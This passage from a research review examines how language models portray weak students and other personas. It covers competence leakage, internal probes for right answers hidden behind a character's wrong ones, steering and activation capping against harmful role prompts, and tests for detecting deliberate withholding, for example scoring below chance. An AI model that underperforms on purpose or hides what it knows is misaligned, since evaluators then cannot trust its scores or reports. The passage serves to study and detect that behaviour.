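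A short persona description can still have some effect, as when ChatGPT played a maths beginner or when "amateur" replaced "expert" in a prompt. But Llama 3.1 8B lost 29 points on GSM8K when its prompt included instructions on how to fail, and about half a point on average when Li and colleagues said only that it was a weak student. Those two figures come from different tests, so a cleaner experiment would use the same questions and models with three prompts: the student's identity alone, the identity with a list of difficulties, and an instruction to make mistakes without any character. If the third prompt lowered accuracy as much as the second, the drops would have little to do with playing a student.

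### A fifth-grader with a short memory

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared simulated children with real ones. The real children were 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged about 8 to 11, who gave more than 71,000 answers to questions about short texts they had read. The researchers told six models to answer as a typical fifth-grader, aged 10 or 11, and added that the student may not always answer correctly.

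The real pupils got 68.7% of the answers right. Of the six models playing children, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.5%, GPT-5.4 scored 97.4%, and the lowest scored 95.6%. Balog and Bakken call this gap a superhuman bias, and writing the prompts entirely in Norwegian didn't remove it. Without scores for the same models with no persona, we can't tell whether playing a child lowered accuracy slightly or had no effect, but any effect was far too small to bring the models down to the pupils' level.

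The researchers then limited what the model could remember. The model read the text and wrote down a few facts, then answered from those facts alone after the researchers removed the text. In single-pass reading, it chose four facts before seeing any question. In targeted scanning, it saw the question first and looked for two relevant facts. The limits come from psychological estimates of working memory, which holds about four items in adults. The table shows the distance from the real pupils' average score in percentage points.

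| Model | Persona only | Two facts chosen for the question | Four facts chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9 | 23.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1 | 22.6 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.7 | 27.1 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.5 | 23.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.8 | 28.1 | 9.1 |

Choosing four facts before seeing the question brought the averages much closer to the children's. Choosing two facts after seeing the question barely helped, probably because a capable model can usually pick the two that contain the answer. About nine in ten questions require only finding information in the text.

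The improvement comes from removing information and has little to do with how the model portrays a child. When Balog and Bakken kept four facts at random instead of letting the model choose the most important ones, the results were about as good. They accept that their method limits how much the simulated child retains but does not reproduce how a child reads, misremembers or misses the point. They also tried a stronger persona prompt describing a below-average student. One of the two models tested with this prompt largely ignored it. The other got closer to the pupils' scores, but not as close as with the memory limit.

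### The competence paradox

Teachers in training could practise on simulated pupils, and developers could test tutoring programs on thousands of them, but both uses require pupils with gaps in their knowledge. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, use the term "competence paradox" for the difficulty of getting a model trained to be broadly capable to behave like someone who knows only part of a subject. They argue that a model can't "unknow" an expert method, so its knowledge will shape even its attempts to play a novice.

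Researchers have proposed three requirements for a convincing simulated student. Suppose a child learning subtraction always takes the smaller digit from the larger one, so that 52 − 37 comes out as 25. A model simulating this child should make the same mistake on 41 − 18 and answer 37. Its explanations should stay consistent with that misunderstanding throughout a conversation. It should also get 58 − 23 right, because that problem doesn't trigger the mistake. A model that gives wrong answers at random meets none of these requirements.

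Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied competence leakage in 130 conversations between human teachers and simulated pupils. They use the term for cases in which a pupil shows knowledge or skill beyond its assigned profile. Each profile listed the pupil's knowledge, misconceptions and way of reasoning. The conversations contained 3,339 pupil utterances and covered first-grade addition, third-grade subtraction and a fifth-grade science lesson.

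The pupil showed too much subject knowledge in 37% of the departures from its profile in addition, 67% in subtraction and 55% in science. In a further 8% to 12%, it showed too much insight into its own thinking, such as noticing a misconception it was supposed to keep. These figures don't give the overall rate of leakage, because the researchers selected conversations in which human annotators had already found at least one departure. The two kinds of leakage together made up at most 44% of departures in the addition lessons, so departures there were less skewed towards leakage.

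In a second experiment, the researchers took moments from the subtraction and science lessons where GPT-5.3, playing a pupil, had broken its profile, and put the teacher's question to five model configurations again. GPT-5.3 broke the profile in 62% of its replies when it received the subtraction questions in isolation, and in 88% when the preceding conversation was replayed. In science, the rate rose from 22% to 37%. A long conversation may make it harder to keep up a misconception, especially when a teacher is trying to correct it, but replaying these conversations would be expected to produce more breaks than an average conversation because each had already led to one. When GPT-5.3 wrote its own side of the conversation afresh, the rates were 70% in subtraction and 33% in science.

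A model playing a character can also reveal knowledge without stating it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, tested this with simulated survey respondents. They collected the names of obscure but real products, ingredients and organisations, then invented a similar-sounding name for each. Psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, became "Psyllyer humb". The prompt described a person who knew little about the field and had never heard of the item.

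The characters complied when asked directly, and none claimed to know the item in 96 questions about 24 real items on each of two models. However, knowledge of the items still seemed to affect ratings. In a separate experiment with three versions of GPT-5.6 and two of Gemini 3.5 Flash, characters rated real items with a good reputation 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts on a seven-point scale. The gap ranged from 0.19 to 0.39 across the GPT-5.6 models and was up to 0.41 for Gemini.

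Items with a bad reputation showed no clear difference overall because two opposite effects cancelled out. Characters rated real household chemicals with known hazards 0.57 points below the twins when asked about the hazard, but they rated real brands with a bad reputation 0.63 points above the twins when asked about buying something. Lee and colleagues suggest that a real name seems familiar, which raises ratings in general, while knowledge of the hazard lowers them when the question is about safety.

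Some of the gap may come from how the names sound. A real person who has never heard of psyllium husk might still prefer it to "Psyllyer humb" because it sounds more like a real product. The researchers tried to match the names, but they acknowledge that the matching was imperfect and that they have no ratings from uninformed people. The hazard result is harder to explain by sound alone. The effect is also modest. In a related part of the study, an expert character who was free to use its knowledge rated the favourable items at 5.5, the ignorant characters rated them at 3.9, and the twins scored 3.4, so the ignorant characters suppressed most of the knowledge the expert showed.

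### Do simulated errors resemble real ones?

A simulated class could match the average score of a real class and still miss different questions. To check for this, researchers correlate the share of simulated students who get each question right with the share of real students who do. A correlation of 1 means the two shares rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

For Balog and Bakken's persona prompts, the correlations were between 0.24 and 0.33, compared with 0.90 between two halves of the real pupils. Random guessing reached 0.41, higher than any of the six models, because a guesser has a better chance on a true-or-false question than on one with several boxes to tick, and the children also found the tick-box questions hardest. The models made so few errors that there was little variation to compare.

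The memory limit helped less in reproducing which questions children miss than in reproducing their average score. The version that came closest to that average gave correlations of 0.22 to 0.38, and for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash they were slightly lower than with the persona alone. Choosing two facts for each question raised the correlations to between 0.29 and 0.46 but matched the average less closely. As a check, the researchers made random persona answers wrong until the average matched the children's, and the correlation was then close to zero.

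Li and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they pooled the answers of their 21 models. On the medical exam, 70% of the questions that medical students found hardest were each solved by at least 90% of the models. On the other three tests, the share was between 22% and 32%. The correlation between question difficulty for the models and for people ranged from 0.13 in medicine to 0.39 in SAT mathematics. A model trained on many medical textbooks can easily recall a fact that few students remember.

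*Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports the best result for simulated students. It describes tests with simulated mathematics classes of 300, each with a fixed mix of students from "below basic" to "advanced". On twelfth-grade questions, the correlation between the class simulated by Gemma 2 27B and real students was 0.78. Llama 3 8B reached 0.42 to 0.44 across the grades. Models that were weaker at answering the questions tended to simulate students better.

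That last finding suggests that some of the realism comes from the model's own limits. A model that can't do advanced algebra will miss advanced algebra questions whatever persona it is given, and many real students will miss them too. Comparing the simulated class with 300 answers from the same model without personas would isolate the personas' contribution. According to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), a 2025 study by Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar found that models told to act as low-, average- and high-proficiency examinees did not consistently perform at those levels. A simulated class of mixed proficiency may therefore vary less in performance than intended.

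### Training a student simulator

Models can also be trained, rather than prompted, to imitate fallible students. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate simulator for each of 60 real learners: 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write in English and 15 mathematics students. Because one person's records are too few to train a model from scratch, they first trained a base simulator for each subject on many people's answers, which taught it common mistakes, and then adjusted a copy to each learner.

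They measured fidelity and responsiveness. Fidelity is how closely the simulator's responses match the learner's, which in chess means how often it picks the move the player actually made. Responsiveness is how readily the simulator reaches the corrected answer after reading a tutor's advice. The table gives the chess results alongside those of Maia2, a model trained to predict human moves at a given skill level.

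| Simulator | Fidelity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with a prompt describing the player | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Maia2 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| StudentSim | 0.51 | 0.91 |

The trained simulators also beat GPT-5.4 on both measures in English writing and mathematics. Training a simulator on real mistakes makes it match an individual much more closely than giving it a description does. The size of this improvement suggests that a model's broad knowledge does not prevent it from simulating a novice convincingly.

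However, fidelity does not directly measure competence leakage, because GPT-5.4 would get a low chess score whether its moves were too good, too bad or just different from the player's. The responsiveness score, by contrast, rewards a simulator for accepting every correction. Real students often need to hear an explanation more than once, so a simulated student that always understands at once may be showing another form of leakage. Still, the simulators were useful in a practical test. Expert players rated a chess tutor trained with one of them as more accurate and more personal than a tutor trained with a student simulated by GPT-5.4.

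### Whether stronger models are worse at playing weak students

Several results suggest that low-ability personas become less convincing as models improve. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 when playing a one-year-old, o1 kept its 99% accuracy while several less advanced models lost accuracy, and Gemini 3.7 Flash matched real fifth-graders less closely than the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, models that were weaker at math also simulated students better.

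Part of this pattern is a matter of scale. The Rasch model, which Li and colleagues use to estimate how hard a question is, gives the chance of a right answer as

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the ability of the person or model and β is the difficulty of the question. Suppose that a persona reduces θ by 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the questions falls from 50% to 27%. A model with θ four units above β falls only from 98% to 95%. The persona has reduced ability equally in both, but the strong model hardly seems affected because the questions are too easy for it. Tests for primary-school children are a poor way to detect a small reduction in the ability of a 2026 model.

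Other results contradict the trend. Among the seven models told to make mistakes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 both had a baseline accuracy of 99%, but Claude's fell by 25 points while o1's did not fall. GPT-3.5, one of the weakest models, lost less than 2 points. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the more capable models generally repeated fewer of the leaks, although the comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.3 because the test cases were its own failures. When set to reason at length, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly less on isolated questions but slightly more when the preceding conversation was included.

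The instructions explain more of the variation than the strength of the model does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.3 received detailed descriptions of their characters' mistakes, while the models that stayed near their highest accuracy in tests by Li and colleagues and by Balog and Bakken received little more than a label. A strong model that follows instructions well may be better at keeping to a detailed profile but no better at guessing what "weak student" should mean for a particular question.

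The o1 result is the best evidence that reasoning models keep answering correctly even when given detailed instructions to fail, but it comes from one model on 100 easy questions. All the models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier. Repeating it with current reasoning models, harder problems and a prompt that requires a wrong final answer would show whether o1 was unable to play a failing student or had not been told that the student must answer incorrectly.

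## Measurements inside the model

When a model playing a weak student writes a wrong answer, the right one may still be present in its internal values. Researchers can look for it there, or change those values to see which ones cause the error. Both methods require access to these values, so the experiments use open models, many of them small. Some experiments create the persona by training or by altering the network directly, which makes their results harder to apply to ordinary persona prompts.

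The models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information between tokens, for instance from the word "student" in the system message to the end of the question, where the answer will appear. A feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each token's list separately, using many units called neurons. The attention heads and the MLP both add their output to the list, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

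### Swapping values between two personas

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) traced how a single identity word changes a model's answers. They gave Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, system messages such as "You are a good student" and "You are a bad student", followed by MMLU questions. They used 16 identity words: four for race or origin, four for colour, four positive and four negative. The prompt ended with "The best answer is", so the model had to answer with a letter without writing any reasoning.

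The persona effects were tiny. On average, the probability of the right answer was 0.27 percentage points lower with the negative words than with the positive ones. The race and colour words showed no consistent pattern. The table shows how often two personas differed on the 14,042 questions, for five of the ten pairs examined.

| First persona | Second persona | Only the first right | Only the second right |
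|---|---|---|---|
| Good student | Bad student | 272 | 245 |
| Good student | Sharp student | 71 | 72 |
| White student | Black student | 188 | 157 |
| Helpful assistant | Asian student | 262 | 227 |
| Helpful assistant | White student | 300 | 246 |

The model got about half the questions right whichever word it received. Changing "good" to "bad" turned 272 right answers wrong and 245 wrong answers right, a net loss of 27 questions. By McNemar's test, only the difference between the helpful assistant and the White student is significant at the 5% level. If there were no real differences among ten pairs, the chance of at least one such result would be about 40%.

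To find where these changes come from, Poonia and Jain used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of the model into another. For the good and bad students, it works as follows:

1. Choose a question that the model answers correctly as the good student and incorrectly as the bad student.
2. Run the good student's prompt and save the output of every component.
3. Run the bad student's prompt, but replace the output of one component, such as the MLP block in layer 2, with the saved output. The later layers then work from the replaced values.
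4. Measure how far the answer moves towards the right option.

The score is the change in the correct option's logit minus the average change across all four options. If the patch raises the correct option's logit by 0.5 and each of the others by 0.1, the average rise is 0.2 and the score is 0.3. Subtracting the average matters because a component can also help by lowering the logits of wrong options.

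For all ten pairs, the largest effects came from the MLP blocks in layers 1 to 3 and the attention heads in layers 9 to 11. Poonia and Jain propose that the early MLP blocks turn the identity word into a richer representation of the persona, which the middle attention layers use to influence the answer. They support this with the finding that the early blocks affect the answer only through later layers. Patching the first MLP layer at the identity word alone also worked almost as well as patching it at every word.

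That second result provides limited information. The identity word is almost the only difference between the two prompts, so replacing its values in the first layer is close to editing the prompt. Any word that changed the answer would probably produce the same result.

The researchers patched individual attention heads and found eight, in layers 9 to 15, that strongly favoured the right answer, and four that worked against it. Five of these twelve heads (four that favoured the right answer and one that worked against it) consistently attended more to race words than to other identity words. Their attention to the identity word fell when the researchers replaced the early MLP values with those from a positive or negative persona, which fits the proposed route from early MLP blocks to later heads. Results by layer were similar in a 3B Llama model, but the researchers examined individual heads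 only in the 1B model. In a small Qwen model, two other layers also had large effects, which the researchers could not explain.

If patching corrects a persona's error, the copied values carry a difference that affects the answer. Patching can therefore locate the cause of an error. But because the copied values come from a run that led to the right answer, the correction doesn't show whether the model computed that answer in the bad student's run but gave a different one, or never computed it.

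Poonia and Jain tested only questions that the helpful assistant got right and the Asian student got wrong. They found that copying values from the assistant's run improved the Asian student's answers, and they infer that the patched components introduce a bias that hampers reasoning. But on 227 other questions the Asian student was right and the assistant wrong, and copying values in the opposite direction would presumably correct those errors too. Because so many answers changed in both directions, most of the changes look like close decisions that any small change of wording could reverse.

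### Personality traits induced through neurons

Researchers can also give a model a persona by changing the activity of its neurons instead of its prompt. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* tests this with the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). For each trait, the researchers identified one set of neurons that was active more often in text showing a high level of the trait, and another that was active more often in text showing a low level. During the tests, they boosted one set and suppressed the other. This gave ten conditions, a high and a low setting for each trait.

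The four main models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. On IFEval, which checks whether replies follow instructions such as a word limit, all ten conditions raised average accuracy, by 10.9 to 15.1%. On BIG-Bench Hard, all ten lowered it, with the largest drop, 39.5%, under low extraversion. The paper defines these effects as differences in accuracy, so they should be percentage points. If so, low extraversion reduced the models' average score on BIG-Bench Hard from about 62% to 22%.

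Both the high and low settings of every trait lowered the score. The researchers interpret this as personality reshaping how the models reason, but if low extraversion harms reasoning because of the personality it creates, high extraversion should help or at least do no harm. The most likely common cause is the intervention itself, which pushes neurons away from the values that the rest of the network was trained to work with. Changing an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would test this, but the researchers describe no such control.

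The gains in instruction-following were also similar for opposite personalities, so at least 10.9 points of the improvement had little to do with any particular trait.

Averaged over all models and tests, the high-openness setting scored 11.2 points above the low-openness setting, and high extraversion scored 10.4 points above low extraversion. The researchers compare such gaps with human psychology, where openness is associated with higher intelligence, and report that 14 of 19 comparisons pointed in the expected direction. However, they also report that openness matched the prediction on seven of eight benchmarks, when the study used only six. A low setting might also score worse simply because it suppresses neurons that are more useful for the tests.

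In the Qwen2.5 family, the effects on BIG-Bench Hard and grade-school mathematics were largest in the 7B model and close to noise in the 14B model, while the effects on instruction-following persisted at every size. The researchers suggest that larger models develop reasoning that personas disturb less. Alternatively, the same change to individual neurons may disturb a larger network less. The study included only one 14B model, so there is little evidence for a general trend.

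They also built a system that chooses personality settings for each question by finding a similar question and using every setting that had solved it. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, this system scored 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for the best fixed setting. But a question counted as solved if any of the chosen settings answered it correctly, which inflates the score in the same way as picking the best of 162 roles after seeing the results.

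### Steering compared with prompting

If directly changing a model's internal activity damages its reasoning, prompting for the same behaviour should do less harm. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind the Performance Gap* with Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire. Auto Steer works on features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. Given a description such as "be humorous", it generates examples with and without humour, finds the features that distinguish them and changes those features while the model writes.

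The researchers used 14 descriptions, including professional, emotional, persuasive and misleading ones, and 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. Unlike Poonia and Jain, they had the models reason before answering. GPT-4o mini rated each reply from 1 to 5 on coherence and on how well it showed the requested behaviour.

| Model and measure | Question only | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
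| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy (%) | 64.1 | 66.2 | 46.3 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy (%) | 85.5 | 86.9 | 73.4 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |

Prompting kept accuracy at or slightly above its normal level, while steering lowered it by 18 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one. This may be partly because the prompts changed behaviour so little. In the 70B model, they raised the behaviour score by only 0.02 points, so the comparison doesn't show how a prompt would affect accuracy if it changed behaviour as much as steering did.

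The pattern across descriptions is better evidence that steering itself damages the model. Steering the 8B model to be educational and accessible reduced its accuracy to 24.7%, about chance level, though an educational manner should hardly interfere with answering exam questions. Adding a prompt that asked for the same behaviour brought accuracy back up to 50.9%, when it should have lowered accuracy further if the character were the problem.

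Some of the lost accuracy came from replies that contained no valid answer, which Sprejer and colleagues scored as wrong. These replies were often incoherent. Across all replies, those rated least coherent were right 30 to 35% of the time, and those rated most coherent 70 to 90%. The researchers conclude that steering disrupts reasoning as well as style, though they tested only one tool at its default strength. A weaker setting might preserve more accuracy.

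### Directions for characters and the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied how three larger models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, represent the characters they play. It found that adjusting a model's activations can limit shifts in character with little apparent loss of ability.

The researchers started with 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies, and had another model judge which replies were in character. They then averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over the in-character replies to get a role vector, a list of numbers that represents the model's typical internal state when playing that role.

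Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these vectors differ most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to professional roles such as evaluators and consultants. The default assistant lay close to the professional end. They therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average internal state when acting as the default assistant minus its average internal state when fully playing a character.

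Steering a model away from the assistant end of this axis made it more likely to adopt a character. When assigned the role of a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally identified itself as Qwen, a language model, but with steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style.

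To keep a model close to its assistant character, the researchers developed activation capping. If h is the residual stream, v is the axis as a vector of length 1 and τ is a threshold, the method replaces h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

The product ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the model's internal state h lies in the assistant direction v. If this value is below a minimum τ, the formula raises it to τ. For example, when τ is 5 and the product is 2, the formula adds 3 in the assistant direction, but it changes nothing when the product is 7. The researchers applied the formula to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

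Without capping, prompts that assign a character likely to comply with harmful requests produced harmful replies 65 to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced that rate by nearly 60%. Scores on IFEval, GSM8K, a harder version of MMLU and a test of emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and some improved slightly.

These capability results don't show that a character far from the assistant reasons as well as the assistant does. Capping moves the model towards its default, and ordinary test questions are unlikely to move it far from that default. The threshold was also close to the assistant's average position on the axis, so most corrections to ordinary replies would be small. Because Lu and colleagues chose the best setting partly by its scores on these same tests, their finding of no loss of capability may be somewhat optimistic.

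A more relevant experiment would be to steer a model away from the assistant and measure its accuracy on mathematics. The researchers note that output quality declined when they steered far in that direction, but as with Auto Steer, the strength of the intervention could be the cause. A better comparison would use the role prompts without steering and check whether accuracy falls as the model's internal state moves away from the assistant.

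### Reading the right answer while the model gives a wrong one

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) looked for right answers inside models that were giving a character's wrong ones. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, the model judges whether a sum is correct, and Bob accepts results whose first digit is one too high. He would call 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false. They created 12 such tasks and trained eight models on each, making 96 "quirky" models.

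They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use the model's internal values at one layer to score whether a statement is true. They trained the probes only on prompts with Alice's name, where the model's answer matches the truth, so a probe could learn to detect either. The two differ when the prompt has Bob's name, so testing a probe on those prompts shows which one it learned.

The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They express the result as the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

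(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling comes from a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap.

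The probes recovered the right answer most reliably from the middle layers. In later layers, their output sometimes matched Bob's answer instead. This pattern might reflect withholding, in which the model represents the right answer partway through the network and then produces the answer that suits the character.

In the arithmetic tasks, Bob's rule changes the first digit of the true result. The model may therefore need the right answer to make his mistakes, so finding that answer inside the model would be unsurprising. Other tasks don't have this problem. When asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, Bob answers according to whether it lies east of Greenwich, which doesn't require knowing its latitude. The best probe still recovered 92% of the gap on that task in the more demanding test. Recovery was much lower on science questions, at 40%.

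The larger difficulty in applying these results to persona prompts is that the models learned Bob through training, not from a prompt. They learned both characters at the same time and received the correct answers under Alice's name, which may have led them to represent the truth whichever name appeared. A model prompted to act as a struggling ten-year-old has had no such training for that character. Mallen and colleagues caution that the finding may not extend to every character a language model can play.

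A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. To test this, the researchers reversed the model's internal state along the direction each probe had learned and measured how much the model's answers changed. Directions found by subtracting the average state for false statements from the average for true ones had far more influence than those found by logistic regression, a standard method of training classifiers. The effect was relatively small in the middle layers, where the simpler directions carried over best from Alice to Bob. So when a probe detects the right answer, that is evidence that the information is present, but it doesn't establish that the information affects what the character writes.

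Later studies looked for other kinds of hidden knowledge. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both from the model's internal values and from its replies alone. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, instead of using an external probe. In both cases, as with Bob, researchers trained the model specifically for the experiment.

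The entropy measurements on Qwen3 don't track the right answer, so they can't show whether a model under a persona works out the right answer but withholds it. A closer test would train a probe to detect right answers on plain questions, then apply it to the same questions under a persona that lowers accuracy, such as the religious persona in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues. If the probe still detected right answers where the model gave wrong ones, that would be evidence that the model was withholding them. If it detected none, the model might never have worked them out, or the persona might have changed how the model represents them so that the probe could no longer detect them.

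## What accuracy changes can show about a character's access to the model's abilities

A character that answers as accurately as the model normally does can evidently use the model's ability on those questions. A lower score is harder to interpret, because a character that hides an ability can score the same as one that lacks it. Further tests could distinguish these cases, but most of the experiments described so far measured only accuracy. The experiments also used mostly short questions, which are weak evidence about planning and long tasks.

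### What a character is

Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, which are trained only to continue text. They distinguish the simulator (the model together with the process that picks each token) from the characters it produces. In their view, the simulator's capacity is "at least the sum" of all its characters' capacities. If so, no character can do what the model can't, but a character could still have nearly all of the model's ability or hardly any.

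They also argue that the model doesn't settle on one character in advance. If a user playing twenty questions with a chatbot asks it to reveal its object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits its earlier answers just as well. Shanahan and colleagues describe this as a superposition, meaning a range of characters that all fit the conversation so far. The prompt "You are a weak student" therefore fits many students, some of whom can solve the baker's problem, and each new reply may come from a different one.

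Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express a similar idea as a formula. The probability of a reply u in a conversation c is an average over the possible states z of the speaker, such as beliefs and goals:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

Test scores should average in the same way. Suppose half of the speakers who fit a prompt get a certain kind of question right 90% of the time, and the other half get it right 40% of the time. A model that reproduced this mixture would score 65%. If calling the speaker a weak student reduced the first group's share to 10%, the score would fall to 45%.

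Chat models don't seem to follow this rule. A weak-student label hardly changed the scores of the 21 models that Li and colleagues tested. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, moves it away from the mixture and towards a single consistent voice, and this may explain the result. In their comparison of base and chat versions of the same models, the base versions predicted human replies about as well as their own, while the chat versions predicted their own much better. The experiment measured resemblance to human conversation rather than accuracy, but if their argument is right, a low-ability label would probably lower a base model's score more than a chat model's.

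Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters*, applied the superposition view to chat models. They trained Alibaba's Qwen models to play about 4,000 characters from Wikipedia, using dialogues the models had generated themselves. When they trained a model on dialogues from a model of a different size, it learned the characters' style easily, but its own abilities limited how much its characters knew. The researchers also counted it as a success when a character declined a question outside its world, such as Harry Potter declining to write a sorting program in Python. A model trained this way may decline many questions it can answer.

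In the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues propose that a language model learns many characters from its original training text, and that post-training then favours certain versions of the assistant. They hold that the model's capabilities limit how well it can portray a character, but accept that post-training can add abilities. For example, no character in the original text knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools. Marks and colleagues explain a model's ability to use the format by saying it learned that *the assistant* knows it. An ability learned that way might be less available to other characters, although they don't test this.

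Other evidence suggests that one character's traits can affect how the model writes another. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip decided between a task that the assistant prefers and one that it avoids. In one example, the model wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time, even though it was writing as the user. Over many such messages, the base version typically gave each result a probability of about half. Here a preference leaked rather than a skill, but the effect resembles the competence leakage in simulated pupils.

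None of these accounts predicts how much ability a particular character will have. That has to come from experiments.

### Why a high score is better evidence than a low one

A right answer that a character could hardly have guessed shows that the character used the model's ability, but only if the reply is in character. If the model ignored the persona, the score reflects the default assistant's accuracy. o1 kept its 99% accuracy while playing a weak student, and its replies were in character, since its weak and strong students sounded clearly different. A study that records only which option the model chose can't show whether it adopted the persona.

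Even a reduced score can be evidence of access. Take 100 four-option questions that a model always gets right without a persona, and suppose a character gets 85 of them right. If the character uses the ability on a share *a* of the questions and guesses on the rest, then

a + 0.25(1 − a) = 0.85,

which gives a = 0.8. The character used the ability on about 80 questions. It may have had access on the others too, so this is a minimum.

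The 15 errors are much less informative. The character would also score 85 if it gave 15 wrong answers on purpose, declined 15 questions, or answered all 100 correctly but the scoring script misread 15 replies. Only the guessing character lacks access to any of the model's abilities, and we can't tell from the score whether the character was guessing.

A prompt doesn't change what the model has learned, so if a persona raises accuracy, the baseline understated the model's competence, unless the persona text contains a hint. On the Last Letter puzzles, a role more than tripled ChatGPT's score, which shows that the default assistant had less access to the model's abilities than the assigned character did.

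### Scoring worse than a guesser

A character that knows the right answers and avoids them can do worse than someone who knows nothing. Suppose it answers 200 questions with four options each. Guessing would give 50 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.1.

A score of 30 is about 3.3 standard deviations below chance. A guesser would score that low less than once in a thousand tries, so something must be steering the character away from the right answers. Psychologists use the same reasoning to detect people who fake memory loss.

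The score also gives a rough minimum for how often the character avoided the right answer. A character that guessed on 120 questions and avoided the right answer on the other 80 would get about 30 right. If it also answered some questions correctly from knowledge, it must have avoided the right answer on more than 80 to get the same score.

Three other explanations need excluding first:

- **Missing answers.** Only replies that choose an option should count. Llama 3.2 3B's score as a physically disabled person, in the experiment by Yin and Huang, was 6.2 standard deviations below chance, but probably because many replies contained no usable answer.
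- **A favourite letter.** A model that always chooses A will score 30 if A is the right answer to only 30 questions. Shuffling the options prevents this.
- **A misconception.** A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger one will choose 25 for 52 − 37 whenever 25 is an option. A character following that rule could get every such question wrong without the model ever working out 15. Researchers should check whether the wrong choices follow a rule.

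A score above chance doesn't rule out a character withholding correct answers. If a model can answer 80% of the questions on a four-option test and its character deliberately gets half of those wrong, random guesses on the rest still bring the expected score to 45%, compared with 25% by chance.

The experiments in which models play students who make mistakes can't provide this evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 27% on GSM8K as a weak student after revising its answers, but GSM8K's word problems have no answer options, so a guesser would score close to zero. Using the same prompt on a multiple-choice version would be a better test.

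### Other ways to separate the causes

The table shows what each reading of a low score predicts, along with the closest experiment described so far.

| Test | Withholding | Non-engagement | Disturbance | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the score with chance | Can fall below chance | Usually stays at or above chance | Below chance mainly through missing answers or a favourite letter | Low scores, but with missing answers |
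| See which questions go wrong | Those hard for a person like the character | Those hard for the model | Close decisions, or no pattern | Balog and Bakken |
| Leave the role and answer again at once | Right answer often returns | Returns less often without new working | Hard to predict | Proposal |
| Give the character a reason to know | Right answer appears | Changes only if the new words engage the ability | No consistent change | Gupta and colleagues |
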